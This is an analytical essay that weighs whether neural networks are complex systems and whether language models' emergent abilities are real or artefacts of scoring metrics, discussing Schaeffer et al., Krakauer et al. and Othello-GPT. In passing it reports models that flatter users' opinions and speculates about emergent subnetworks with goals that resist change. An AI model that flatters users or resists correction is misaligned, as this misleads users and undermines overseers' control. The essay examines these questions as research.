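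The 2021 paper had already argued that neural networks have no separate modules, so developers struggle to locate the cause of an error and cannot remove all errors with short patches to the code. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that safety methods for software will not carry over to machine learning, just as methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software.

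Drivers and investors, however, have goals of their own and look for ways around a rule, while a neuron only computes a number. Steinhardt raises this objection himself. He replies by pointing to similarities that don't require the components to be agents, such as the redundant copies and the new behaviours that appear with scale. He adds that networks organise themselves in such varied ways that developers can lose track of what a network has learned. For example, researchers noticed only after large automated tests that some models tended to flatter users' opinions.

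He also thinks that agents could form at a level between the single neuron and the whole network. He compares this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which, as he describes it, part of a person's brain drives a compulsion and produces reasons to keep it, even though no single neuron wants anything. He argues that if this happens in brains, it may also happen in artificial networks. The comparison shows at most that such a subnetwork is possible. Brains and artificial networks differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't show how likely such a subnetwork is or how large a model would have to be to contain one.

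His remaining reply is that networks operate among agents even if they contain none. Users, for example, look for prompts that get around a developer's safeguards. If AI writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce than others, that style may spread until people and later models have both adapted to it. This reply is convincing, but it concerns the larger system of the model, its users and the companies around them. Researchers might fully understand a network through its parts and still fail to predict what happens when millions of people use it. The textbook also treats AI companies and governments as complex systems, and that part of its case would hold even if networks turned out to be simple.

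Steinhardt acknowledged in 2023 that the most troublesome features of complex adaptive systems, resistance to change and emergent goals, were not yet common in neural networks. He expected them to arise later, so the analogy was mostly a forecast at that point.

One reader of Steinhardt's post called its thesis partly circular, since people who call a system complex because they find it hard to understand will naturally also find it hard to control. The same reader complained that most of the examples stop after one failed intervention, whereas people who want to control a system try again and learn from each attempt. The reader also noted that Steinhardt cites the United States government as a failure of modularity, because its separate branches have found ways to extend their powers, but doesn't ask how much worse things would have gone with no separation. Another reader suggested that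 interpretability research might one day identify modules inside networks, which engineers could then test in isolation.

The most technical objection came from a commenter on an online forum, in response to a similar argument that reductionism is not enough for complex systems. The commenter replied that the argument assumes component analysis must be linear, as if an analyst could only add up the separate effects of the parts. Analysts can also combine parts with nonlinear equations, statistics and repeated calculation, and the commenter gave epidemic models as an example. In the simplest of these, the infected share of the population, I, changes at the rate

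dI/dt = βSI − γI

where S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, β measures how readily infected people pass it on, and γ is the rate at which they recover. The term βSI is nonlinear, because it multiplies two quantities that both change. The model also has a sharp threshold. Infections rise if βS is greater than γ and fall if it is smaller. Epidemiologists can estimate β and γ from data on contacts and recoveries, and so predict a sudden change in the whole population from facts about its members.

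The objection shows that nonlinearity or a sharp change is not enough to defeat component analysis. But the epidemic model works because it assumes that people are interchangeable and mix at random, much as the gas formula does with molecules. Hendrycks argues that the parts of a neural network are too specifically connected for such averaging and too entangled for a simple mechanism. Answering him would require finding components of a network that combine in a tractable way, then using them to predict an ability before a test reveals it.

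## The case that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

The argument that neural networks are complex systems begins with abilities that appeared in larger models without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University replied that in many of these cases the models had probably been improving steadily, and that the scoring rule hid early progress and exaggerated later progress. They define an emergent ability as a change in a model's outputs that is both sharp and unpredictable as scale increases, so their criticism does not apply to abilities that are new in large models but grew gradually. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

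Researchers had suspected that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric before Schaeffer and colleagues published their paper. "Beyond the Imitation Game", which introduced BIG-Bench, had reported a task on which accuracy jumped but the loss did not. Wei and colleagues had tested the idea and found it to be an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues turned it into a formula, drew predictions from it and checked them.

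### From a smooth loss to a steep score

Suppose the answers to a task are L tokens long, and the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law when the number of parameters N grows:

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right token, so

p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose a researcher gives a point only if all L tokens are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p multiplied by itself L times:

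accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

A researcher who counts wrong tokens instead will find about L(1 − p) of them, a number that falls in step with p. For answers of ten tokens, the two ways of scoring compare like this:

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact-match score (p¹⁰) | Expected number of correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an increase, adds 49.

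The usual graph appears if we also assume that each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, which happens when a is about 0.3. If the first model has a p of 0.5, then five models, each ten times larger than the one before, will score 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. A model ten times smaller than the first would answer about one question in a million correctly. The scores stay near zero and then rise steeply, even though the loss halves at every step.

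Even so, the score on this curve takes a ten-thousandfold increase in size to rise from 0.1% to 65%. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 0.9% to 80% with a 26-fold increase, so the loss on these sums must have fallen much faster. In the formula, the total loss on the answer is the negative logarithm of the exact-match score. The estimated total is about 6.5 for the smallest GPT-3 model, 4.7 at 6.7 billion parameters, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion. It fell by roughly 5% with each doubling up to 6.7 billion parameters, and by roughly half with each doubling after that.

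The early figures are unreliable because the smallest model got only 3 of the 2,000 sums right and may have guessed them. If the small models were guessing, their real loss could have been much higher, and the decline as steep from the start as it was later. Either way, the loss on addition eventually fell far faster than the loss on ordinary text, which drops by less than a fifth per doubling when a is 0.3.

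Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law as an illustration and don't depend on its exact form. But they need the loss on the particular task to fall smoothly, and scaling laws establish this only for the average over all text. Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss itself bend on three BIG-Bench tasks, at the model size where the exact score began to rise sharply. Slides from a Stanford seminar, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), also list the need for an underlying scaling law among the doubts about the argument.

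Independence is the other assumption, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is false. If a model gets half of its answers completely right and the other half completely wrong, its p and its exact-match score are both 0.5. For ten-token answers, that score is about five hundred times what the formula gives. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed at 99% per turn would have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake, but the best model's chance fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes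 in later ones. So p^L is a reasonable guide to the general shape of a curve, but it predicts particular scores poorly.

Wei and colleagues had objected that long answers don't explain every jump, because abilities also jump on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the usual scoring rule for these tests has its own distortion. It awards a point if the model gives the correct option more probability than any other. If there are two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that if a test reports only whether an underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ, the result can jump while Z changes gradually.

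The scoring rule explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark averages over many questions. The average will jump only if a large share of them cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

### Scores too low to register

If a small model's true accuracy is 0.001 and the test has 100 questions, the chance that it gets every question wrong is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A researcher who sees that score of zero may conclude that the model can't do the task at all. With 1,000 questions the chance of a zero falls to 37%, and with 10,000 it is less than one in 20,000.

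Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to estimating a coin's bias. F flips can measure the probability of heads no more finely than 1/F. All-or-nothing scoring makes the problem worse because p^L shrinks quickly. In the ten-token example, a model with a p of 0.5 has an exact-match score of about 0.001, so it will probably get none of 100 questions right. But those 100 answers contain 1,000 tokens, and a researcher who scored each token would find about 500 correct.

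Some of the test sets behind the reported jumps were small. A BIG-Bench task on logical arguments that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so a single answer moved the score by three percentage points. But Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 problems of each arithmetic type, enough to detect an accuracy of a fraction of a percent, so small test sets cannot account for its long flat stretch on three-digit addition. Schaeffer and colleagues treat small test sets as a secondary cause, and also mention the shortage of large models, which leaves wide gaps on the right-hand side of the graphs.

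### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues took the four models in the GPT-3 family that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt, and then scored the same outputs with different metrics.

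Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. Under token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. When they compared answers of different lengths, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This comparison is the best evidence for the formula because it tests a specific prediction.

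The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects to nearly every part of this argument. It argues that edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 is only one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but is wrong by 7,000. The survey also points out that Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a logarithmic vertical axis for the enlarged test sets. This makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest, though most people would call it a large jump. The claim that the results match the formula also rests on how the curves look, without error bounds or a statistical test.

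The logarithmic axis is defensible because it shows whether the small models were improving before the exact score rose, which is the point in dispute. The objection to edit distance is more serious. A model can bring its answers closer to the right ones by learning how many digits a sum should have and which digit it usually starts with, neither of which requires adding. Steady progress on edit distance may therefore come partly from learning these patterns rather than learning to add.

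Four models are also very few to support a claim of smoothness, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Forecasting the 175-billion-parameter model's score from the scores of the other three would have been a stricter test of whether performance is "predictable".

### Which BIG-Bench metrics show jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query the other model families with reported jumps, so they used the published results on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if a model family really gains an ability suddenly, the jump should appear on every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by the scoring should cluster on a few metrics.

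They searched for jumps with a formula from the creators of BIG-Bench, which divides the range of a curve by its typical step from one model size to the next:

emergence score = ±(highest − lowest) / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign is negative if the lowest result comes after the highest. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and steps of 5, 10 and 70. The median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* uses this example to argue that Schaeffer and colleagues were too strict, because they counted only emergence scores above 100. The formula is very sensitive to how flat the curve is before it rises. If the four results were 5%, 5.5%, 6% and 90%, the emergence score would be 170, even though the overall gain is the same.

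Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed a possible jump. Schaeffer and colleagues then used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. On this list, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

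A more direct check used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score. When there are two possible outcomes, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the correct one, so raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24. The jumps disappeared in this demonstration, which covered three tasks according to the survey.

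Wei and colleagues had found that, on three multiple-choice tasks, larger LaMDA models had lower loss on both correct and incorrect options because they gave less extreme probabilities. The average losses for correct and incorrect options separated only at a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially at that size. This complicates the result, because a continuous measure can improve as small models grow even if they get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

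Wei and colleagues also found that performance on some tasks jumped even under metrics that give partial credit, and Schaeffer and colleagues have a better reply to this finding. Two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare an answer's wording with reference answers. In simulations, both scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU measures matching runs of one, two, three and four words and combines the four results by multiplication, so even a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four. A metric can therefore give partial credit and still change abruptly. This makes the jumps under BLEU and ROUGE weaker evidence of sudden abilities than they seemed, though the simulations don't show that the metrics caused them.

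### Jumps made on purpose

If a scoring rule can create a jump, researchers should be able to create one in models where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities in image models, so they tried to produce some through their choice of scoring rule.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with small networks of different sizes, trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a metric, the share of test photographs with an error below some cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the share stayed near zero and then climbed steeply. Networks that classify handwritten characters or digits produced similar curves when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. If single-image accuracy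 rises from 60% to 90% to 99%, for instance, the chance of getting five in a row right rises from 8% to 59% to 95%.

These experiments show that a metric alone can produce the familiar sudden jump in several kinds of network, but they can't show that it caused the jumps seen in GPT-3 or LaMDA. The researchers also chose their cutoffs to produce the effect, whereas exact match is the usual way to grade arithmetic.

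### How far the claim reaches

The paper's claims became milder between versions. The May 2023 preprint said that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the conference version, Schaeffer and colleagues say that the metric is possibly responsible for some of them. Both versions state that language models may still have emergent abilities. The later one adds that some abilities might appear abruptly because the scaling law itself has a break. It also discusses a proposal that training text consists of many separate subtasks and that larger networks can learn more of them. A task that needs several subtasks would then become possible only once a network had learned them all.

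Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that, among so many curves, a few may look like jumps through noise alone. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (they put it at around a million). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concluded that metrics explain some reported cases but not all, because other researchers have found sharp changes under continuous measures.

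A smooth curve under one metric does not make a jump under another unreal. Someone who uses a model to add up a bill needs every digit to be right. Sinha and colleagues work out what this means for long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake is fatal, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. At even odds, an improvement in p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the task from 69 steps to 693. The gain is under one percentage point on a test of single steps and tenfold on a test of whole tasks, and both numbers are correct. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a related argument, that the right choice between two similar metrics depends on how much each gain is worth to people. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric depends on what people want. They knew of no study of whether human judgments of a model's work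 have thresholds of their own.

Stanford's publicity was much bolder. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) presents the paper as an answer to an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because the models were unpredictable. The article concludes that nobody needs to worry about accidentally creating artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and quotes Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming" if such an AI emerges.

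The experiments don't support that much confidence. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after the large models existed and researchers knew which tasks had shown jumps in performance, whereas a forecaster has to choose the task and the metric beforehand. Small errors in p also become large errors in the score that matters. For a ten-token answer, a forecaster who expects a p of 0.90 when the true value is 0.95 will predict an exact-match score of 35% and see 60%. The paper more modestly recommends continuous metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for anyone who prefers exact match. Schaeffer later studied why such forecasts remain difficult.

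The article also reports that language models are not greater than the sum of their parts, but Schaeffer said only that there is no evidence that they are. The study compared whole models of different sizes and did not examine their parts, so it could not have produced such evidence.

### In-context learning as the common source

Another argument against emergent abilities does not depend on the shape of the curves. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), propose that most of the supposed abilities are a single one, in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the examples in a few-shot prompt. A model that answers logic questions after seeing solved examples may be extending a pattern without having any general ability to reason.

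In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues tested this with four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words, which requires knowledge of linguistic form more than reasoning. Wei and colleagues had classified the grammar test as a task that improves smoothly, so of the two, only Hindu Knowledge counted as an emergent ability. Lu and colleagues concluded that the abilities that look like reasoning require in-context learning, and that instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, improves performance without giving models real reasoning.

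In-context learning explains GPT-3's arithmetic only in part, because the largest model could still do about a third of the three-digit additions without any examples. In-context learning also needs explaining itself. Small models see the same examples and can't use them, so it is an ability that improved with scale, and nobody set it as a training goal. Tracing dozens of surprising abilities to one source would still help researchers, because they would then have one thing to explain and forecast. But how in-context learning works is an open question, as three of the same researchers acknowledge in a later study.

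*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) examined instruction-tuned models, which can do many tasks without examples and so seem to contradict the argument. The study produced 90 such models from versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and compared them with the untuned originals. Only the originals were given examples. The two kinds of model tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. On the BIG-Bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the instruction data, the tuned models solved nothing that the originals could not solve with examples.

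Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mostly extends what a model learned from its original training text. They connect this with other researchers' finding that tuned models struggle with unfamiliar versions of familiar problems, such as addition in base 9. They also conclude that language models can only extend existing patterns, not make truly novel inferences, and that people who see them as an existential threat overstate the danger.

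The evidence for the modest conclusion is good, at least for models of this size, but the broader conclusion doesn't follow. If tuned and untuned models succeed on the same tasks, tuning probably adds little, but that doesn't show how far the original abilities extend. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also could not inspect the original training text, which may have included some of the test tasks.

Both studies used models that are now old or small. The survey questions whether the 2024 results still apply, citing later models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem before answering, and neither study tested the effect of this training.

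## The case from complexity science that a jump in scores is not emergence

Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed with Wei and colleagues about what the jumps meant, but both groups looked for emergence in curves of test scores. Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, think test scores can't establish emergence, whether they jump or climb gradually. In their view, a system shows emergence when its parts are organised so that someone can predict what it will do from a few summary variables, without knowing the details.

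### A shorter description that still predicts

Their main example is a fluid. A large glass of water holds about 10²⁵ molecules. To predict its motion molecule by molecule, a physicist would need three position coordinates and three velocity components for each one. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a few bulk quantities, such as density, pressure and flow velocity, and equations that link them directly to one another. Engineers can then predict the flow through a pipe without knowing what any molecule is doing.

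This replacement is called coarse-graining. It uses a rule z = Π(x) to turn the full microscopic state x into a short summary z. Someone who knows the current z must be able to predict its later values without going back to x, so two microscopic states with the same z must lead, at least approximately, to the same later z. Krakauer and colleagues say that such variables "screen off" the details, and they call the rules that connect the variables an effective theory.

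Under this definition, emergence need not be sudden or surprising. A few molecules have no useful density or pressure, and the fluid description becomes accurate only gradually as their number grows. Surprise depends on what the observer knew beforehand, and hardly anyone knows enough about a language model's training text to say which of its abilities should be surprising. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but no one would call the result emergent.

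If they are right, the dispute over metrics can't settle whether language models show emergence, because emergence is compatible with a smooth curve and even a real jump in scores is not enough to prove it.

Krakauer and colleagues complain that writers on language models use "emergence" for things already described by more familiar words, such as "learning" and "compression". One critic on an online forum noted that some researchers use a circular definition, in which large language models are defined partly by their emergent abilities, and emergent abilities are defined as those that only larger models have. Policymakers also encounter the word, and may not know which meaning a researcher intended.

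The complaint is only partly fair. Krakauer and colleagues admit that no single definition is generally accepted, and Wei and colleagues stated theirs openly. The ambiguity becomes a problem when a writer switches meanings, as the textbook does when it compares GPT-3's arithmetic to army ants.

### Five conditions

According to Krakauer and colleagues, the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold. They discuss possible examples of each in neural networks:

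| Condition | What has to happen | Possible example in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components produces a new organisation that allows a shorter description | A language model's loss drops as it acquires an internal representation of syntax |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that allows a new description | The statistics of an image network's weights change form at the point where its performance starts to improve again |
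| Compression | The system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them | A model trained on Othello moves represents the board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to encode regularities | Some small language-model-like networks form units for abstract properties |
| Generalisation | Abilities acquired on one task work on different tasks | Language models extend the course of physical systems without further training |

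The second condition requires a new organisation as well as a rapid change. The jumps on benchmarks, which Wei and colleagues called phase transitions, show only the rapid change, because no one can see a network's organisation in its scores. The comparison with physics is also loose. Water freezes as one quantity, temperature, falls, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, an enormous body of text, or both.

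Krakauer and colleagues apply the same standard to double descent, in which the loss on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Simple linear regression can also show this pattern, so they don't count it as evidence of emergence. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the loss peaks at the point where the statistics of the network's weights change, so the change in performance coincides with a reorganisation inside the network.

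The list is looser than the definition it accompanies, because "at least some" sets no minimum and almost any useful network generalises to some extent. Krakauer and colleagues even say elsewhere in the paper that the generalisation seen in language models has little to do with emergence in the technical sense. The requirement for summary variables that predict is clearer, and their argument depends mostly on it.

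### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage. The effect comes from large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms bonded in a regular pattern, not from design, learning or selection. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour by following simple rules.

Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which means they get much of their structure from a complex environment. Evolution or learning puts it there by adjusting the components individually, so little of a trained network's structure arises on its own. If the training text contains many worked sums, training may simply have put in the ability to add. In the extreme case, a model would have a separate detail for every detail of its environment. It might perform very well, but it would contain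 no shorter description of that environment, and so no emergence.

Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Each bird in a flock keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. But anyone who claims emergence in such a system has to identify both the local mechanism and the property of the whole, which for a language model means looking inside the network.

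Ant colonies and economies are knowledge-in systems too, so the distinction does not separate neural networks from the textbook's main examples of complex systems. The distinction is also less clear than the quartz example suggests. Whether training "programmed" GPT-3 to add, for example, depends on how many sums its training text contained and how far the model went beyond them.

Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence from sharp improvements and untrained abilities provocative but incomplete. To complete it, someone would have to show that the abilities are general and do not rely on memorised examples or shortcuts, that simpler models lack them, and that nobody could have expected them given the training text and the size of the model. They say no one has conclusively verified any of these points.

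### A board inside an Othello model

The best-studied candidate for emergence in a network involves no jump in scores and no increase in scale. Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board in which each disc must be placed so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "C4", with no board or rules, but the model's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on data that excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

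A board position is a natural coarse-graining of an Othello game. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. The question is whether the model uses the board position as a summary of the game.

Li and colleagues looked for the board with probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The researchers then altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed, and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could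 reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so the probe rather than the model may have worked out the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions. A later experiment largely answers this worry. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its colour. Linear probes then read the board with over 99% accuracy. Adding a single vector to the activity at each layer could also flip a disc in the model's internal board, which reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10.

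Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that Othello-GPT's internal board causes its predictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with these interventions. There are better reasons for caution. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may also use a shortcut. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how Othello models extrapolate from a small amount of information, and found that they tend to rely on the set of legal next moves. A model with this tendency could treat two different boards alike if they allow the same moves. However, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned very similar features of the board.

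The other reservation is that the model may be less compressed than it first appeared. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues concluded that the model probably works out the board with many independent local rules instead of one short algorithm. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues found that short sets of rules accurately describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The others seem to take part in more distributed computations.

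Readers of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that the model has only eight layers, while a game can last 60 moves and each change of colour depends on earlier ones. The model therefore can't replay the game move by move, and applying many rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

A messy process can produce a simple summary. Pressure is useful even though molecules collide in complicated ways. The local rules matter for predicting when the internal board will be wrong, but they don't show that it is a poor summary the rest of the time.

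### Does emergence make a network easier to control?

The textbook treats emergent features as an obstacle to making systems safe. Krakauer and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that emergent descriptions "provide levers for control and design". Without emergence, people could influence the world only by working on its smallest parts. Engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics only because its large-scale properties are enough to predict its behaviour.

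These two claims are compatible. It may be very hard to predict a fluid's flow from its molecules but easy to predict it from pressure and density. Hendrycks is concerned with the step from parts to whole, while Krakauer and colleagues are concerned with predictions made entirely at the level of the whole. An engineer who can predict the flow from pressure and density often doesn't need to predict it from the molecules.

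How complex a network looks can depend on the variables used to describe it. Li and colleagues described the discs on Othello-GPT's internal board as black or white, and concluded that the board was "nonlinear in an essential way" and that editing it took repeated small adjustments. Nanda and colleagues studied the same network but described the discs as "mine" or "yours", and could edit the board with one vector addition per layer. Much of the apparent complexity had come from the black-or-white description.

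But these researchers knew in advance that they were looking for a board. Nobody has a comparable list of summary variables for a language model that writes programs and discusses law. A developer cannot use an effective theory that no one has found to control a model, so whether the reversal helps with safety depends on how hard the variables are to find and whether there are few enough of them to be useful.

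Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, show with a tiny example how an obvious summary can fail. A network has two weights, a and w, and its output is u = aw. Training should bring u to 2, and it changes the output at the rate

du/dt = (2 − u)(a² + w²)

The output u is 1 whether the weights (a, w) are (1, 1) or (2, ½), but it starts to rise at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so the output alone isn't enough to predict what training will do next. Together, u and K = a² + w² are enough to predict how both will change, but this summary is no shorter than a list of the network's two weights.

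Wang and colleagues got a better result with a larger network, which had 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters and was trained on three inputs. They derived 15 summary variables that predicted the network's outputs on those inputs throughout training, with errors of about 10⁻¹³. The method works as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs.

The 15 variables don't determine what the network does with other inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that for networks of this type, under mild conditions, an exact summary of the output for every possible input needs at least two variables per neuron. Each neuron puts a bend in the graph of the output, and the position of the bend and the change in slope can vary independently. For 240 neurons this means at least 480 variables, or two thirds of the number of parameters.

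The proof concerns exact summaries of very simple networks, and an approximate summary might be much shorter. It still points to a difficulty for safety, because whether a short summary exists depends on which behaviour it has to predict, and developers often want to know what a model will do with inputs no one has tried.

Researchers also need a way to check whether a proposed summary is a good one. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, used a measure that compares how well a summary V predicts its own next state with how well the network's individual units X¹, …, Xᴺ predict it:

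Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A positive Ψ is sufficient evidence of emergence. In their network of 500 units, Ψ was negative throughout, even after a partial correction, because many units carried the same information and the sum counted it repeatedly. The researchers could therefore interpret only changes in Ψ. It fell early in training and then recovered, but only when the network had a real pattern over time to learn. They also took V from a narrow layer built into the network for that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how to find summary variables in an ordinary language model.

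Even a good effective theory may not be enough to predict what comes next. McKenzie notes that physicists have discovered most new states of matter by accident, although they understand materials far better than anyone understands language models. He also lists epidemics, economic instability and political polarisation among problems that involve emergence and are often hard to control. Recessions still happen even though economists have summary variables such as unemployment and interest rates.

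The reversal therefore holds only where someone has found summary variables that cover the behaviour. Elsewhere the textbook's warning still applies, but developers lack control because they don't yet have the right description, rather than because of emergence itself. If a short description may exist, it makes sense for researchers to search inside networks for it, though Hendrycks expects little from that kind of work.

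### Havlík's defence of emergence in networks

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that neither the slope of a curve nor a comparison with smaller models can define emergence. He argues that if laboratories had only ever trained large models, they could not have identified an ability as emergent by comparing sizes, but the ability would still exist and have causes. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) nevertheless concludes that the abilities of neural networks are emergent, because networks are nonlinear systems of many interacting parts, and no one can deduce what the whole will do from what each neuron does.

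He adapts Bedau's idea of weak emergence. He argues that training a neural network is the equivalent of Bedau's step-by-step simulation, because the only way to find out which abilities a network will acquire is to train it. This argument does not depend on jumps, so the rescoring by Schaeffer and colleagues does not affect it.

Havlík also disputes the claim that in-context learning explains the abilities away. A network processes the solved examples in a prompt the same way as any other input, and its response depends on its whole structure. He therefore sees no reason to attribute an ability to the examples rather than to the model.

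His main evidence that training is underivable is its sensitivity to small changes. In one experiment he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights again. This shows that no one can predict the final weights, but the abilities may still be predictable, because networks with very different weights can do the same things. Similarly, the pressure of a gas is predictable even though the paths of its molecules are just as sensitive to small changes. The seven Othello models learned similar features despite their different designs. Rajpal and Goodman also measured how independent a learned representation is of the fixed settings of the network around it. Their score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 during training, where 1 means that the representation carries no detectable trace of those settings.

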